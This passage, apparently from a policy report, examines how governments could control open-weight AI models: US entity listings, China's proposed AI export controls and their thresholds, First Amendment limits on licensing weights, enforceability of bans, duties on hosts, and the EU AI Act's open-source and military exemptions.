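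Washington can also put pressure on foreign developers through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), the Trump administration seemed certain in July 2026 to add some Chinese technology companies to the list. A listed company would find it harder to buy what it needs for its next model, but people could still use the models it had already published.

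### China's proposed controls

China's government has more influence than Washington over the supply of open models, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest ones. On 16 October 2026, its ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of them related to AI. Developers would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that met any one of three tests. ChinaTalk (2026) compared the tests with existing Chinese models:

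| Test | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations in training | None; the largest runs had used about 2 × 10^25 |
| At least two trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 |
| Among the world's top ten in public evaluations | Unclear, because the draft names no official ranking |

The parameter test matters most at present. Many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of a very large model processes each piece of text. Such a model takes less computing power to train than its size suggests, so the test based on operations can miss it. A developer could avoid the parameter test by keeping its model just under two trillion parameters.

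The ranking test could cover many qualities besides overall performance, including specialised skill, safety, training efficiency and how often people use the model. A popular, efficiently trained model might therefore need a licence even if many others were more capable.

The controls would apply to a model's weights, source code and design, and to methods for training and running it more efficiently. They would not apply to anything already public, so people could keep sharing Kimi K3. ChinaTalk notes that this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

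Developers could probably keep publishing after that. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), says open-source releases will get automatic licences, with "immediate approval upon filing". The article is good evidence of how the government wants foreigners to see the policy, but weaker evidence of what officials will do in a crisis. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), warns companies not to rely on the concessions until the final rules appear.

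Even an automatic licence would require a developer to tell officials before publishing a model, and officials could later start refusing licences. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models, although it is not doing so now.

Under the draft, a foreigner who sends questions to a model on a Chinese company's servers would not count as receiving an export, whereas the American order of June 2026 required a licence for such use. China is thus trying to control the transfer of the technology itself while leaving its companies free to sell access to hosted models abroad.

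Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists high-performance AI agents for defence systems among the proposed outright bans, along with certain tools that write malicious code for attacking such systems. A foreign army could still download a general-purpose Chinese model and build its own agent with it, if the developer had permission to publish the model.

China had apparently not adopted the new controls by early December. Public consultation ended on 15 November, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described them as a proposal on 3 December in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

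However, a temporary registration system has been in force since 16 October. Chinese companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. It is less clear whether they must register before they publish weights. ChinaTalk points out that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. In ChinaTalk's view, the ministries want to know what companies are exporting before they decide what to license.

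### Weights and free speech

An American licensing system would face a constitutional problem that China's does not, because the First Amendment makes it very difficult for the government to require permission before someone publishes speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

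The closest precedent is a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges agreed with him that the code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the case did not settle the question.

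A developer could argue that weights deserve the same protection as Bernstein's code because researchers study them to learn how models work. The government could reply that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, while nobody can read a trillion numbers. Neither argument is clearly decisive. A judge might also distinguish between a university that publishes weights for research and a company that publishes them to attract customers.

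Protections might resemble those the Supreme Court required in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films. The court held that a censor must decide quickly, and must go to court and prove its case to stop a film. If the same applied to weights, a regulator could delay a release only briefly, and could block it only with evidence that the model was dangerous. That would protect developers from officials who never answered. But a thorough test of whether a model helps people make a virus can take months, whereas a censor can watch a film in two hours.

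The speech problem is much smaller for the other controls, because a limit on chip sales restricts the sale of goods and a ban on helping a foreign army customise a model restricts a service. This gives the US government a legal as well as a practical reason to prefer the chokepoints that Khawam recommends.

### Could a government ban open weights?

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what form a ban on open-weight models could take and whether anyone could carry it out. The answer depends on who would have to obey it. A government could forbid developers to publish the models, order websites to delete the files, or punish people who use the models.

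A ban on publishing a model is the easiest control to enforce, because a country has few companies capable of training a frontier model, officials know where they are, and each has a lot to lose. But the ban works only before publication and only on developers within the government's reach. Ordering websites to remove a published model is less effective, since people can share the file in other ways.

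Punishing people for using a banned model would be very difficult. Just Security reports that developers have built at least 100,000 models on Meta's Llama series alone. If the government banned one Llama model, officials would have to work out which of these models were built on it. Digital fingerprints wouldn't help much in identifying modified copies.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that people share published weights around the world "in minutes", so an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. The article still argues that mandatory safety reviews are ineffective unless the government can ban models that fail them, so someone has to find a way to restrict dangerous open models.

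Peng's objection is strong against a ban on foreign models that people can already download, but much weaker against a review before an American company publishes, because the company still has the only copy. To stop dangerous releases everywhere, a government would need other countries to hold similar reviews. China's draft would give its officials advance notice of major releases, and so a chance to review them, but the draft's tests measure how large or successful a model is, not how dangerous.

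Tridgell and her co-authors also ask what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it depends on. If a ban worked, countries that build their national models on foreign weights would no longer get new versions.

### Hosts and customisation services

A company that runs an open model for customers can do much of what a closed developer does, including blocking requests, keeping records, closing accounts and obeying court orders. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) suggests that policymakers concentrate on these companies because they are often best placed to act. It also recommends that governments abandon export controls that miss their aims.

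Hosts matter most for the largest models because very few criminals own the two servers that Kimi K3 needs. Most would have to rent servers or pay a host for answers. A host that sells answers sees every request, while a cloud company that rents out whole machines knows who is paying and how much computing power they use, but usually not what they ask the model. So governments could reasonably impose stricter duties on hosts that sell answers.

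Criminals would look for a host in a country with weak rules, and anyone can run a smaller model at home. An army avoids hosts by using its own servers. Duties on hosts would therefore mainly restrict people who want a very large model but can't afford the hardware, which probably includes most criminal gangs and militias.

Controls on customisation services would be a real obstacle for a foreign defence ministry with money but few engineers. If the ministry has downloaded an open-weight model and wants an American company to fine-tune it on drone footage, the US government can require the company to get a licence and can fine it for working without one. Such controls would not have stopped the Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT, since they did the fine-tuning themselves.

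A network that splits a model among its participants has no single host, but many participants may rent servers from the same few cloud companies. A government could then order those companies to stop serving them. The network would survive if enough participants owned their machines or could move to another country.

### Open models and armies under the EU AI Act

Özcan and colleagues think existing rules are not equipped to deal with the risks of open-weight models. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the most ambitious attempt so far, but it makes exceptions for both open models and military use.

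Developers that publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare some of the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires of other developers. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data. The exception doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk, so on paper the Act holds the most capable open models to much the same standard as closed ones. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

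The Act's exception for armies is much wider. It exempts any AI system supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. A ministry that also used its surveillance system for ordinary policing would have to follow the Act for that use.

The developer of a powerful open model has to consider whether it could help people make weapons, but once a defence ministry downloads the model for purely military work, the Act doesn't regulate what the ministry does with it. EU countries left this gap deliberately to keep control of their own defence. National law and the laws of war still apply, but neither gives the developer a say in how the ministry uses the model.

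The exception applies equally to closed models, so publishing the weights did not create the gap. However, the developer of a closed model can partly fill the gap with a contract, as Anthropic did in the United States. The only equivalent for an open model is a use-based licence, which is hard to enforce against an army.

The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but such an order does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. If the model belongs to a network with no company behind it, the Commission may struggle to decide who should receive the order.

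### The tools compared

Laws governing users apply however the model is owned. Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime whether the attacker used Claude or GLM-5.2, and a parliament can set rules for its own army's use of either. But these laws depend on catching the criminal, or on a government willing to restrain its own forces. The table compares legal tools that act earlier, assuming the people concerned live in a country willing to use them.

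| Arrangement | Limits on chips and rented computing power | Tests or licences before release | Orders to withdraw the model | Duties on hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed company model | Can slow training and limit how many customers the company serves | Effective, since the company holds the only copy | Effective, except on a customer's sealed network | Effective, since the company is the host or chose it |
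| Open-weight release | Can slow the next model, but do little to stop people running this one | Effective until publication | Useless for copies already made | Effective for people who rent, but not for armies with their own servers |
| Volunteer-trained and published model | Weak for home computers, stronger for rented servers | Effective if a coordinator decides when to publish | Useless for copies already made | The same as for an open-weight release |
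| Model held in pieces by a network | Weak for home computers, stronger for rented servers | Effective only if somebody can stop the network from starting | Effective only if enough participants obey | Can affect participants who rent servers or storage |
| Model run by a public or international body | Can slow training, unless member states supply the chips | Effective if members agree to them | Effective if members agree and the body has not published the weights | Members set them, since the body usually runs the service |
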